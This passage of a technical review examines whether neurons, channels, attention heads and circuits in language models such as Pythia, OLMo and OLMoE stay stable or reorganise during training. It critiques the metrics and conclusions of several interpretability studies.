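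Excess correlation uses only activations, so it measures when a neuron fires but not what it then adds to the residual stream. If a neuron's output vector turned towards different tokens while its input vector stayed the same, the neuron would still count as recurring, even though its effect had changed.

A neuron's status can also change when the neuron itself doesn't, because the status depends on four other models. A neuron just above 0.5 can drop out because its counterparts in those models have drifted or because the sample of text was slightly unfavourable. Some of the lost 20% may therefore be stable neurons, and the experiment could understate persistence as well as overstate it.

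Researchers could test stability directly within one run, without other seeds, by correlating a neuron's activations at step 100,000 with its activations at step 300,000 on the same text and comparing its output vectors at the two steps. Testing all 36,864 neurons this way would also show whether the universal ones are typical.

Neurons that recur across all five seeds are probably not representative of the rest. The data and vocabulary largely determine their functions, so they would be expected to keep those functions during training. The remaining 94% of neurons could all change function without lowering the persistence figure. The experiment therefore supports a claim only about a small group of neurons that is probably more stable than most, and the result can't be extended to the neurons that carry functions in general.

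The timing of the checkpoints limits the evidence further. The first is at step 100,000, a quarter of the way through training, and by that point Pythia models have long been able to handle subject–verb agreement. Many universal neurons may have formed in the first one percent of training or only shortly before the first checkpoint, and the checkpoints can't distinguish between these cases. They can show that the neurons persisted through the middle half of the run. Determining when the neurons appeared, and whether others appeared and disappeared earlier, would require checkpoints from the first quarter.

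### Channels that match across Pythia seeds

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) does cover the whole of training, but it studies residual stream channels instead of MLP neurons. It compares pairs of Pythia models with different seeds, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters and at 29 checkpoints between step 0 and step 143,000. All but the first checkpoint are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so early training is covered as thoroughly as late training.

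Their method resembles excess correlation. They gave both models 627 sentences and averaged each channel's activation over the tokens of each sentence. For every channel in one model, they found the most strongly correlated channel in the other, then measured the pair's correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating the activation space of one model. The difference between the two correlations, averaged over all channels, measures how much better the model's own axes match than random ones. They left out the first token because its very large activations would have inflated the results (in Pythia, the channels with very large activations differ between seeds).

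At step 0 the difference ranged from −0.002 to 0.006 across the five sizes, and the average, 0.003, was not significantly different from zero. By the end of training it ranged from 0.009 to 0.017, with an average of 0.014. The difference grew slowly at every size, with no sharp starting point. The largest increase came after about step 30,000, or 60 billion tokens, and the difference was still growing at the last checkpoint.

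These effects are small. In two finished Pythia-160M models, matched channels had an average correlation of 0.30, and most of that would remain after a random rotation. Universal neurons have an excess correlation above 0.5, but the contrast is partly due to selection, because the channel figure averages over every channel and the neuron figure covers only the top few percent of neurons. Neurons and channels also differ structurally, since an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a special status, and the residual stream has no such step. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the optimiser Adam may nonetheless favour particular channels, because it scales the update of each weight separately. A channel might also respond to the same things as a few MLP neurons if it gets most of its input from them.

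Model size affected the correlations more than it affected the gap between real and rotated axes. In the 14-million-parameter model, the correlations rose quickly and levelled off, with or without rotation. In the four larger sizes, they peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, within the first 1.4% of training, then fell and only partly recovered. The gap kept widening slowly throughout.

De Varda and colleagues also compared which sentences each model represents as similar, a measure that rotation doesn't affect. At 160 and 410 million parameters, the two seeds became more alike on this measure throughout training, even while their individual channels matched less well than before. These two kinds of similarity can thus move in opposite directions in a real language model, as they can in theory under CKA.

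The late increase also means that some channels in these models must still have been changing after step 30,000, about 21% of the way through training, because the match between two runs can change only if channels in at least one of them change their responses. Diehl Martinez and colleagues report that nearly all layers in larger Pythia models stabilise at roughly that point. The two findings are compatible, because they concern different model sizes and because a change of about 0.01 in average correlation could easily go unnoticed in a score for a whole layer.

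## Factual-recall neurons in OLMo-7B and OLMoE

Wang and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on particular answers, whereas the GPT-2 experiment selected neurons that had counterparts in other training runs, regardless of their function. In the dense OLMo-7B, the most important neurons kept changing until the last checkpoint. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, they changed more slowly as training went on, and Wang and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models consolidate early. Ten months later, Zhou and colleagues tracked the same OLMoE model and reported that its neurons keep reorganising throughout pretraining.

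### How routing enters the score

In OLMo-7B, every token passes through all 11,008 neurons of each MLP block, and the 32 layers contain 352,256 neurons in total. OLMoE has 16 layers, each with 64 experts of 1,024 neurons, for a total of 1,048,576. In each layer, the router sends each token to eight experts, and so to an eighth of the layer's neurons. The layer multiplies each of the eight experts' outputs by a weight the router assigns, then adds the results.

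As described earlier, Wang and colleagues score a neuron by how much its output raises the log-probability of the correct token. Their version for mixture-of-experts models, Gated-LPI (LPI stands for log-probability increase), includes the router's weight in that output:

output of neuron v in expert E = gate_E(x) · m · v

Here gate_E(x) is the weight of expert E for the stream x, m is the neuron's activation and v is its output vector. A neuron with an activation of 3 in an expert with a weight of 0.2 contributes 0.6v. If the router later halves that weight, the contribution falls to 0.3v and the score changes, even though the neuron is unchanged. If the router stops choosing the expert for these prompts, the score drops to zero. Turnover in OLMoE can therefore come from changes in the router as well as in the neurons.

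The ranking uses the absolute value of the score, so the top 1% can include neurons that make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues also rank what they call attention neurons. Each pairs a row of an attention head's value matrix, which picks up information from earlier tokens, with a column of the head's output matrix, which writes to the residual stream.

### Mostly spelling questions

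The scores come from 906 prompts, such as "The capital of {} is the city of", covering 12 of the 47 relations in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). Wang and colleagues use the term "relational facts" loosely for these prompts, since 482 ask for the first or last letter of a word, 100 ask for an antonym, and only 48 ask for a country's capital or language. If each prompt counted equally, the results describe neurons for spelling more than for facts about the world.

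The metric for these prompts is HIT@10, the share of prompts for which the right answer is among the model's ten most probable tokens. It is lenient for the letter questions, because a model that had learned only to answer with a single letter could score about 38% on them by chance.

### The top 1% from checkpoint to checkpoint

At each checkpoint, Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the highest scores and computed the Jaccard index between that set and the next checkpoint's. Two random sets of this size would have an index of about 0.5%.

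| Units | Early peak | At step 200,000 | Last comparison | Share of the set kept at the last comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, MLP neurons | 27% (step 70,000) | 17.1% | 44.2% (step 1.2 million) | about 61% |
| OLMo, MLP neurons | 10.2% (step 70,000) | – | 4.9% (step 600,000) | about 9% |
| OLMoE, attention neurons | 44.9% (step 100,000) | 33.4% | 57.7% (step 1.2 million) | about 73% |
| OLMo, attention neurons | 24.6% (step 70,000) | – | 15.1% (step 600,000) | about 26% |

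OLMoE's longer training doesn't explain the gap between the models. Both train on 4.19 million tokens per step, and between steps 100,000 and 600,000 the index for MLP neurons averages 25.3% in OLMoE and 6.1% in OLMo.

Wang and colleagues interpret OLMoE's rise, dip and second rise as phases of exploration, refinement and consolidation. The dip may come from the spacing of the checkpoints, which are 100,000 steps apart from step 100,000 onwards and closer together before that. The value at step 200,000 is the first to span the longer gap, and sets of top neurons taken further apart in training would share fewer members even if the neurons changed at a constant rate. The second rise is better evidence of a real change because the gaps are equal from there on, and it suggests that OLMoE's top neurons change more slowly late in pretraining.

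Slower change doesn't show that one core lasts throughout training. Testing that stronger claim requires comparing distant checkpoints, and the only such comparison is between steps 100,000 and 300,000. Wang and colleagues report that about 13% of the MLP neurons and 27% of the attention neurons survived. These figures are probably Jaccard indices, since the reported random baselines match that measure. If so, about 23% of the MLP neurons and 42% of the attention neurons survived.

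The figure of 23% is well above what random turnover would leave. Only 29% of the MLP set survived the first 100,000 of those steps, so if the next 100,000 had removed a similar share at random, about 9% would have been left. Some neurons must be much more likely than others to be in the set. They could be a lasting core, or they could be neurons near the cutoff that dropped out at step 200,000 and later returned.

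A second measure, positive-gain concentration, is the share of all increases in importance between two checkpoints that went to the 1% of neurons that gained most. It averages 48.9% for OLMoE's MLP neurons and 26.4% for OLMo's. Wang and colleagues select the 1% afresh for each pair of checkpoints, so the measure does not establish their conclusion that nearly half of the gains keep reinforcing the same neurons. The average could be 48.9% even if a different group gained the most each time.

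### What consolidates early is the layer profile

The claim that OLMoE consolidates within 100,000 steps, or about 8% of its training, rests mainly on layer-level measurements. Wang and colleagues gave each layer an importance score at each checkpoint and correlated these profiles across every pair of checkpoints up to step 600,000. The average correlation for MLP layers is 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.54 in OLMo, and for attention layers it is 0.97 and 0.49. OLMoE's averages barely change when checkpoints up to step 1.2 million are included. But an OLMoE profile contains only 16 numbers, each summarising 65,536 MLP neurons. Despite the stable layer profiles, the study also found that about 70% of the top neurons dropped out of the top set between steps 100,000 and 200,000.

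Their other layer statistic divides the fluctuation of each layer's score by the absolute value of its mean, and gives 0.37 for OLMoE's MLP layers and 5.01 for OLMo's. This ratio is unreliable when the mean is close to zero, which can happen because scores may be positive or negative. A fluctuation of 0.05 gives a ratio of 0.1 if the mean is 0.5, but 5 if the mean is 0.01. A few layers with means near zero could account for most of OLMo's figure.

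### Is the dense model really so unstable?

OLMo's falling overlap is surprising. Groeneveld and colleagues lowered its learning rate steadily to a tenth of the peak, so the weights should change less between late checkpoints than between early ones, and the overlap should rise. Different neurons may really become important for these prompts as training continues, or thousands of OLMo's neurons may have such similar scores that tiny changes alter which ones rank in the top 1%.

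A noise ceiling would help to distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues compare their results only with random sets. A Jaccard index of 0.05 between the top-1% sets at different checkpoints would show real turnover if two halves of the prompts gave sets with an index of 0.60 at a single checkpoint, but it would be weak evidence of change during training if the two halves gave only 0.10.

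Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, give some independent evidence from a later release of OLMo-7B. For 160 facts, they traced each predicted token back through the network at 40 checkpoints up to step 200,000 and in the final model, recording which attention heads and whole MLP blocks contributed more than a threshold amount. The model first reached 80% accuracy on locations at step 25,000 and on people's names at step 70,000, but the heads involved kept changing long afterward. The number of heads in use rose from 113 to 423 of 1,024. Heads that contributed, on average, to more than a tenth of the tokens in a sentence were fairly stable. Heads that contributed only to specific answers changed more, and the set at step 200,000 had a Jaccard index of 0.2 with the final set.

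Hakimi and colleagues emphasise that this low figure comes from the last checkpoint before the final model. But in their sample, that checkpoint is about 450,000 steps before the final model, more than two thirds of training, so the figure can't show whether the heads were still changing near the end. The MLP blocks looked much steadier than the heads. This is compatible with the turnover among OLMo's MLP neurons, since neurons can change within a stable block. Hakimi and colleagues also warn that their method tends to classify large units as general.

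Even if OLMo is less stable than OLMoE, the experts may not be the reason. Muennighoff and colleagues note that the two models also differ in training data and hyperparameters. OLMo has twice as many layers and uses about five times as many parameters per token. Wang and colleagues list the data as a possible confound and describe OLMoE's mixture as heavier in code and mathematics. By the developers' token counts, however, code makes up about 2.5% of OLMoE's data and 13% of OLMo's. Researchers can't separate the effect of routing from these other differences with only one model of each kind. They would need a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model trained on the same data with the same schedule, preferably from several seeds.

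Routing could also raise OLMoE's overlap without making individual neurons more stable. All the prompts for a relation end in the same words, so the router probably sends them to mostly the same experts, and neurons in other experts have little chance of reaching the top 1%. If the top 1% always came from the same tenth of the experts, chance alone would give a Jaccard index of about 5%. That is as high as OLMo's final value, but OLMoE's values are several times higher.

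### Removing the top neurons

Wang and colleagues then masked the highest-ranked units and measured the relative fall in HIT@10, averaged over checkpoints.

| Units removed | OLMoE | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Top attention head | 0.06% | 16.46% |
| Top ten attention heads | 9.44% | 50.43% |
| Top 1% of MLP neurons | 35.47% | 96.19% |

The contrast for heads is stronger than it appears, because ten heads are 4% of OLMoE's 256 but only 1% of OLMo's 1,024. Wang and colleagues conclude that OLMoE spreads its knowledge over many components and that constant turnover makes OLMo fragile. The first conclusion is plausible for these prompts, but the evidence doesn't establish that turnover causes fragility, only that the two models differ in both.

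It's also odd that OLMo depends so heavily on a set of neurons that changes so much. If the top 1% were an arbitrary selection from thousands of nearly equal neurons, removing it should do little harm. Perhaps most neurons enter and leave the set, while a few stay in it permanently and are needed for almost any prediction. In that case, the collapse would be weak evidence about factual recall. Wang and colleagues don't report the damage on unrelated text, which would test this, or the effect of removing random sets of the same size, which would show how much of the damage is specific to the chosen neurons.

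Zhou and colleagues did compare targeted with random removal, in the finished instruction-following version of OLMoE, and their results make OLMoE look less robust. They set to zero the 10% of neurons in each layer that were most important for one kind of text. Removing the set for mathematics cut the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 68% to 0%. Removing the set for code cut its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 37% to 0%. With a random 10% removed instead, the model still scored about 54% on GSM8K and 21% on HumanEval. OLMoE can therefore lose a whole ability when enough of the right neurons are removed, though some of the damage may be general, because the sets include neurons that are also important for other kinds of text.

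### The same OLMoE, ranked by magnitude

Zhou and colleagues rank neurons by routing-aware magnitude profiling (RAMP). For neuron i in expert e, the score is

I = √( Σ (p·a)² ) · ‖w‖

where p is the router's weight for the expert, a is the neuron's activation, ‖w‖ is the length of its output vector, and the sum runs over all tokens in a sample of text. Unlike Gated-LPI, this score doesn't depend on any correct answer. A neuron that writes a large vector with no bearing on the next token gets a high RAMP score and a Gated-LPI score near zero.

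They applied it to eleven kinds of text at 34 checkpoints between step 5,000 and step 1.2 million. Neuron rankings at neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.939, but the average correlation between the first and last checkpoints was 0.337. Expert rankings were steadier than neuron rankings in 5,775 of 5,808 comparisons of neighbouring checkpoints. A second model, OpenMoE, followed a similar pattern, with medians of 0.842 for neurons and 0.916 for experts. Over its whole record, however, the ranking of OpenMoE's experts by how many tokens they received had a correlation of 0.190, lower than the 0.450 for its neurons, so a coarser measure isn't always more stable.

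Zhou and colleagues come closer to measuring a noise ceiling. They compared rankings from two samples of text at the same checkpoint, in 240 OLMoE cases selected because neurons changed while routing barely did. The median correlation was about 0.845, so a different sample of text can alter the ranking more than training does between typical neighbouring checkpoints. The drop to 0.337 is far too large for that noise to explain.

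In the same cases, they split each neuron's change in importance into two parts, one from its expert as a whole gaining or losing importance and the other from redistribution inside the expert. The second part was larger in every case, with a median share of about 78%. Selecting cases with steady routing favours that result, so the share may well be lower over pretraining as a whole.

### Why the two conclusions differ

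Much of the disagreement between Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues arises because their claims concern different units. Wang and colleagues' strongest evidence for early consolidation is that layers keep their relative importance. Zhou and colleagues claim that reorganisation continues among neurons within layers, and Wang and colleagues' own neuron sets support this.

Most of the remaining difference between the two studies comes from how far apart the compared checkpoints are. Wang and colleagues mainly compare successive checkpoints, and the set of units can change less and less from one checkpoint to the next while still drifting far from where it began. Zhou and colleagues' successive comparisons also look stable, and the reorganisation is clear only when they compare the first checkpoint with the last.

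The rank correlation of 0.939 and the Jaccard index of 0.442 also needn't conflict, because the first compares full rankings and the second compares only top-1% sets. If scores at two checkpoints followed a joint normal distribution, perhaps after taking logarithms, a rank correlation of 0.939 would correspond to a top-1% overlap of about 0.65, or a Jaccard index just under 0.5. That is close to Wang and colleagues' final value of 0.442, measured over a longer gap between checkpoints. A rank correlation of 0.337 would correspond to an overlap of only about 0.07. These figures are only a rough guide, because the real top neurons may be steadier than a normal distribution implies.

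The remaining difference is in what the studies measure about a neuron. It is quite possible that OLMoE keeps the same core neurons for spelling and capital cities while its ranking of neurons on general text changes almost completely. Neither study reports a comparison of the top 1% of neurons by Gated-LPI at the first and last checkpoints, which would test this directly.

### After pretraining

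Developers usually train a pretrained model further before releasing it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers to instructions. Preference optimisation then trains it on pairs of answers, with one marked as better. Zhou and colleagues followed neuron rankings through these stages in a newer release of OLMoE and in Instella, another mixture-of-experts model.

| Stage | OLMoE, median neuron-rank correlation | Instella |
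|---|---|---|
| Before and after supervised fine-tuning | 0.972 | 0.853 |
| Before and after preference optimisation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| From there to the final release | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Very little changes after supervised fine-tuning, and the small changes that remain in Instella are inconsistent. Among the neurons whose share of their expert's importance changed most, only 57% to 61% changed in the same direction on fresh text, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

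Short training could explain part of this. For the first release of OLMoE, Muennighoff and colleagues used about 608,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 60,800 for preference optimisation, after pretraining on 5.1 trillion tokens. But the length of a stage can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning changed Instella's neuron rankings about as much as 90 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining changed OpenMoE's. It also changed Instella's rankings more than either of the two preceding stages did.

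## The subject–verb agreement circuit in Pythia

Yao and colleagues tracked the circuit for one rule of English grammar, that a verb agrees in number with its subject, in Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M. The OLMo and OLMoE studies, by contrast, followed thousands of neurons scored on a mixture of prompts. In most Pythia runs, the circuit shrank early and then kept most of its core neurons, while the attention heads that carried their signal often changed.

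### A rule learned by step 2,000

A typical pair of prompts is "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". The model should prefer "is", "was" or "has" after the first prompt and "are", "were" or "have" after the second. The noun just before the verb doesn't help the model choose the verb, because it may be singular or plural whatever the subject is.

A pair counts as correct only if the model ranks the right verb form higher after both prompts, so a model that always ranks the singular higher scores zero. All the models start out roughly this way, and none reaches 2% through step 512. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the Pythia-410M seeds is 96.9%, and Pythia-1B scores 99.0%. These figures fall to 91.7% and 94.8% by the end of training. The late errors come from sentences in which the second noun differs in number from the subject. Apart from this decline, behaviour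 has settled by step 2,000, which is 1.4% of the way through training.

### Necessity and sufficiency

To measure what a group of units contributes, Yao and colleagues use the agreement gap G, the average log ratio between the probability of the right verb and that of the wrong one. In the finished Pythia-1B, G is 3.48, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. For a set of units C:

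```
necessity    Nec(C)  = (G − G_avg) / G
sufficiency  Suff(C) = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_partner)
```

G_avg is the gap after mean ablation of C. G_swap is the gap when the units in C take their activations from the partner sentence, whose subject has the opposite number. G_partner is the gap when the model runs on the partner sentence but the original verb still counts as correct, so it is normally negative.

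Yao and colleagues built a small circuit for the finished Pythia-1B. Mean ablation of the circuit lowers the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so its necessity is 2.72/3.48, or 78%. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from the partner sentence lowers the gap to −2.29, a drop of 5.77. The partner sentence itself has a gap of −3.48, which is 6.96 below the original, so the circuit's sufficiency is 5.77/6.96, or 83%.

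"Sufficient" is slightly too strong a word here. The rest of the model runs normally during the swap, so a high score means that the circuit can steer the choice of verb, not that it could make the choice alone. The more common test removes everything outside the circuit, but Yao and colleagues avoided it because "everything outside" a single component is hard to define.

### Relevance patching and k50

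Yao and colleagues first rank the neurons with relevance patching (RelP), an existing attribution method. The score is the activation-times-gradient score described earlier, averaged over 400 pairs of sentences, but with a modified gradient. RelP runs the model normally, then computes the gradient as if each nonlinear step multiplied its input by a fixed number, the ratio of the step's output to its input on that sentence.

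The toy model from the beginning shows why this helps. In that model, an ordinary gradient gives neurons A and B scores of zero because C is saturated. If we instead treat C as multiplying its total input of 2 by one half, A and B each score 1, and together they account for the whole lead of 2.

Yao and colleagues then intervene on the top-ranked neurons together, at the position of the subject noun. They define k50 as the size of the smallest top-ranked set that is both necessary and sufficient to at least 50%:

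k50 = the smallest k for which min(Nec(top k), Suff(top k)) ≥ 50%

They tested only sets whose sizes were powers of two and interpolated between them, so the counts are estimates.

### Fewer neurons, mostly the same ones

| Model | Step 2,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 0 | 766 | 55 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
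| Pythia-410M, seed 5 | 477 | 311 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 9 | 472 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 3 | 491 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 4 | 446 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

In Pythia-1B, k50 falls from 555 neurons to a few dozen while accuracy barely changes. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were in the larger set at step 8,000. Twenty of them are in the set at step 50,000, and 18 are in the final set of 31. Two random sets of 21 and 31 neurons, drawn from 131,072, would almost certainly share none.

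There is no noise ceiling for these sets, but a robustness check gives a rough substitute. When Yao and colleagues scored the neurons of Pythia-1B in two other ways, each alternative shared 42 to 44 of its top 50 neurons (84% to 88%) with RelP's top 50. After step 18,000, 18 of 21 neurons (86%) stayed in the set, which is within that range, so most of the apparent loss could be uncertainty about which neurons belong there. Agreement is much worse further down the ranking. One alternative shared only 356 of its top 1,024 neurons with RelP's, so the membership of the 555-neuron set at step 2,000 is probably much less certain.

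A neuron can also drop out of a k50 set without changing. If the strongest neurons grow stronger, fewer neurons are needed to reach 50%, and weaker ones drop out even if they still contribute. The fall from 555 to 31 is therefore better evidence that the function became concentrated than that some 500 neurons stopped contributing. A separate measurement supports this reading. A pool of 1,024 neurons added necessity beyond that of the heads alone, and the top 16 neurons supplied 12% of that addition at step 2,000 and 52% at the end of training.

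The smaller models mostly follow the same pattern. For each seed, Yao and colleagues compared the neurons that were in the k50 set at every checkpoint after step 8,000 with that seed's smallest set. The median overlap was 85%. In seeds 2 and 9, the set grew again late in training but retained 23 of 23 and 34 of 36 earlier members, respectively.

Seeds 3 and 4 are exceptions. Both had sudden spikes in training loss, which Van der Wal and colleagues had already identified, and k50 rose again at the same points, around steps 83,000 and 123,000. Only one of seed 4's 35 neurons at step 50,000 was in its final set, but that model also lost much of its ability at agreement and had to relearn it. None of seed 3's 12 neurons at step 50,000 was in its final set, although its agreement behaviour suffered no comparable setback. Seed 3 shows that a set can be small and seem settled for tens of thousands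 of steps, then be completely replaced with hardly any sign of it in the model's behaviour.

### New heads for the same neurons

Attention heads carry information about number from the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. For each head, Yao and colleagues report the lower of its necessity and sufficiency scores. L13 H7 means head 7 of layer 13. Layers and heads are both numbered from 0, so the last of Pythia-1B's 16 layers is layer 15.

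| Step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The leading head at step 2,000 has almost no measurable role by the end of training. In Pythia-410M, the three most important heads changed between step 2,000 and step 143,000 in all ten runs, and the leading head changed in six.

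Neurons can stay in the circuit after the heads that use their output drop out, because that output isn't tied to any particular head. A neuron at the subject position adds its output vector to the residual stream there, and every head in a later layer can read from that stream. If training adjusts L13 H7 to read the direction for "plural", a layer 5 neuron that writes in that direction starts to affect the model's prediction through that head without any change in the neuron's own weights.

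At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues tested this by swapping each top-ranked neuron's activation for its value on the partner sentence, then repeating the swap while holding fixed what one head receives from the subject. Any effect that disappears must have gone through that head. The neurons acted mainly through L15 H7 early on, later through both L15 H7 and L13 H7, and by the end mostly through L13 H7. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already in the set at step 8,000, when the neurons still acted mainly through L15 H7, so the same neurons must have changed routes.

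Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, diffuse circuit serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one, but they don't identify the cause of the change. In Pythia, a layer's attention and MLP blocks both read the residual stream as it was before that layer, so no neuron can process the output of a head in layer 15, the last layer. Neurons in layers 14 and 15 can process the output of L13 H7, which may be an advantage of the new route. The rise in the highest RelP score at the prediction position, from 0.01 at step 2,000 to 0.69 at the end of training, is consistent with this. But in two of the smaller models the leading head moved to a later layer, so this can't be a general explanation.

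Whether the circuit in Pythia-1B has settled therefore depends on what one tracks. Its core of subject neurons was in place by step 18,000, or 13% of training. A new head had also taken over as the leading one by then, but its score kept rising for the rest of the run. The source of its information shifted too. At step 8,000, L13 H7 took number almost entirely from the subject, but by the end its effect through the preposition was about half as large as its effect through the subject. Tracking only which neurons belong to the circuit would miss these changes in the head. Hakimi and colleagues also found that MLP blocks in OLMo-7B were more stable than heads, though at a coarser scale. The stable core in Pythia-1B has only about 20 neurons, so it is weak evidence about the broad sets of thousands that Wilam found drifting in OpenCoder.

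### The finished circuit

For the final checkpoint of Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues cut the circuit down by hand to 18 neurons and L13 H7. (These aren't the 18 neurons that survived from step 18,000, since only ten of them act at the subject position.)

The ten subject neurons, in layers 1 to 12, detect plurals. Their average activations are between 1.0 and 3.6 for plural nouns and near zero for singular nouns and non-nouns. L13 H7 carries the signal to the prediction position, where eight neurons in the last two layers act on the verb, three promoting the right form and five opposing it. Mean-ablating those five widens the agreement gap by about 25%.

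The circuit scores 78% and 83%, close to the 83% and 88% of the whole region it was drawn from, which has about 6,000 times as many neurons. The circuit also works on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%. Sufficiency drops to 42% when an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Presumably other neurons handle the last step in such sentences.

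Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they made several judgement calls in building the circuit and that it isn't the complete mechanism. For example, L15 H2 still carries some of the signal. They also excluded the first MLP block because ablating it at the subject position raised the loss by 0.82 nats. They suspect that this block produces the information about grammatical number that the circuit then moves.

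### Semantic roles: stable nodes, changing connections

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, describe a similar split between units and connections. Their prompts test whether a model predicts a noun with the right semantic role. "The courier delivered the package to the" should end with a destination, such as "office", while "The courier delivered the package with the" should end with an instrument, such as "truck". The units, or nodes, are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The connections between them, or edges, are weighted by attribution score.

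They count a circuit as consolidated once its top 20 nodes have a Jaccard index of at least 0.6 between successive checkpoints, meaning at least 15 of the 20 stay the same. In Pythia-1B this happens between step 128 and step 50,000, depending on the role. They describe the refinement that follows as changes in edge weights that don't restructure the circuit.

The threshold is easy to reach, however. The final circuits have 18 to 22 nodes, of which two to seven are heads, so most of the rest must be the model's 16 MLP blocks. Two sets of 20 nodes that both contained all 16 blocks would have a Jaccard index of 0.67 even if they shared no heads. Some heads seem to come and go late in training. The circuit for expressions of time has no heads at step 71,000 and seven at step 143,000, though part of that increase may come from connections narrowly crossing a cutoff. The result is good evidence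 that the same MLP blocks stay involved, but weaker evidence that the same heads do.

### Circuits that appear only for a while

A finished circuit may not show what the model did earlier in training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied prompts in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a store and John then hands a drink to someone the model has to name. The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M gives the right name the higher probability in only 32% of cases, which is worse than guessing, even though its loss on ordinary text is falling steadily. Accuracy dipped similarly in nine other training runs at the same model size.

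The cause is partly a group of heads that copy the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced those heads' outputs with averages from prompts with no repeated name, the preference for the right name improved in all four models they tested. In the finished model, another head suppresses the repeated name and gives 93% of its attention to the second "John". It gave that word less than 1% at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. Transplanting the head's final weights into the early checkpoint closed 35% to 68% of the gap to the final preference, depending on model size.

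If researchers had identified the suppressing head in the finished model and traced it back through training, they would have seen it become active around step 3,000 and could reasonably have concluded that the circuit formed then. They would have missed the copying heads that drove the model's answers before that.

A model's reliance on a circuit can also drop sharply at the very end of training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applied the same kind of name task to OLMo-2-1B, a newer model from the Allen Institute. It found that the circuit's necessity was between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage, some four trillion tokens later, but only 9% to 13% after the short annealing phase. Measurements from the main stage therefore did not predict how much the released model relies on the circuit.

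### Wasserstein neurons

In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) link grammar to neurons with unusually distributed pre-activations. A neuron's pre-activation, k·x, is the number it computes before applying its nonlinear function. They collect each neuron's pre-activations over many tokens, rescale them to mean 0 and variance 1, and measure their Wasserstein distance from a standard bell curve, which is the average distance the values would have to move to match the curve. Wasserstein neurons are those with the largest distances.

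Kong and colleagues picked the top 1% of neurons at the final checkpoint and traced them back through training. In the second MLP block of the Pythia models, the distances of these neurons rise sharply within the first 25,000 steps (about 50 billion tokens) and correlate strongly with accuracy on a grammar test across checkpoints. But the curves can't show how much the membership of the top 1% changed during training, because they follow only the neurons that ended up in it. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many things about a model improve together early in training.

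Kong and colleagues' ablations are better evidence. At a series of checkpoints in Pythia-1.4B, they set only the negative pre-activations of the same 5% of neurons to zero. The more unusual these neurons' values had become, the more the ablation reduced grammatical accuracy, with little or no such trend for control groups of neurons. The model evidently came to rely more on the neurons that ended up with the most unusual values, though these may not have been the most unusual group at step 25,000.

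## Neurons for Python grammar in OpenCoder-1.5B

Wilam tracked the thousands of neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B that respond most to each of 169 pieces of Python grammar, at 35 checkpoints from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens. The first twenty checkpoints are only 1,000 steps apart. None of these sets of neurons stopped changing during training, although Wilam had expected, before looking at the data, that most would. In most of the Pythia runs, by contrast, the core neurons of the much smaller agreement circuit stayed the same once the circuit had shrunk to a few dozen neurons.

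### How a construct gets its neurons

As explained earlier, Wilam looks for neurons that respond more strongly to a construct, such as the "for" loop, in its grammatical role than to the same word elsewhere, for instance in a comment or a string:

```
in role        for item in orders:
out of role    label = "ready for review"
```

If a neuron's activation at the word "for" is a, its score is:

score = average of (a − μ)/σ in role − average of (a − μ)/σ out of role

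Here μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on ordinary code, measured separately for 20 kinds of position. A neuron that averages 1.4 in loops and 0.4 elsewhere scores 2 if its σ is 0.5, but only 0.1 if its σ is 10. The 7,373 highest-scoring neurons, the top 5%, form the construct's carrying set.

A program generates 720 prompts of each kind per construct by placing each of eight basic structures in 90 different surroundings. It picks names, nesting and neighbouring statements at the rates found in 253,398 real Python files. A second set of prompts, with the same structures in new surroundings, gives a noise ceiling of about 0.84, so noise alone produces a turnover of about 0.16.

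The prompts are synthetic and short, with a median of 55 tokens, while OpenCoder trained on real code in 607 programming languages. The neighbouring statements were also unbalanced for eight compound constructs, including "for", "if" and "while". *Calibrated concept profiles* could correct this for only two constructs, and the overlap between checkpoints changed by at most 0.008 for those two. The imbalance can affect which neurons are on the list, but it probably has little effect on how fast the list changes.

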